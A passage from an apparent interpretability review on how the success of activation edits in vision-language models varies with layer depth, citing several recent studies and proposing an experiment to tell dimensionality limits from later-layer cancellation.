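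In models that combine vision and language, an edit's success may also change with depth because the model moves information between tokens. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that probe accuracy and the effect of edits both peaked at layer 21 of 36 in the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), edits were strongest between a quarter and half of the way through three models and weaker near the output, although that ranking depends on how the experimenters scaled the edits. *Line of Sight* (2025) found that erasing all the image tokens after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of a model's answers. By then, the model had apparently moved the information to other tokens, so editing the image tokens would achieve little whatever their dimensionality.

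To separate these causes in a vision network, one could measure the effective rank of the activation changes at each layer and compare the effects of three edits of equal length: one along each image's gradient, one along the best fixed direction and one along a single autoencoder feature. If dimensionality limits control, the effect of the fixed-direction edit should shrink relative to that of the gradient edit as the rank rises. If later layers cancel the edit, the gradient should be small and all three edits should have little effect for their length.
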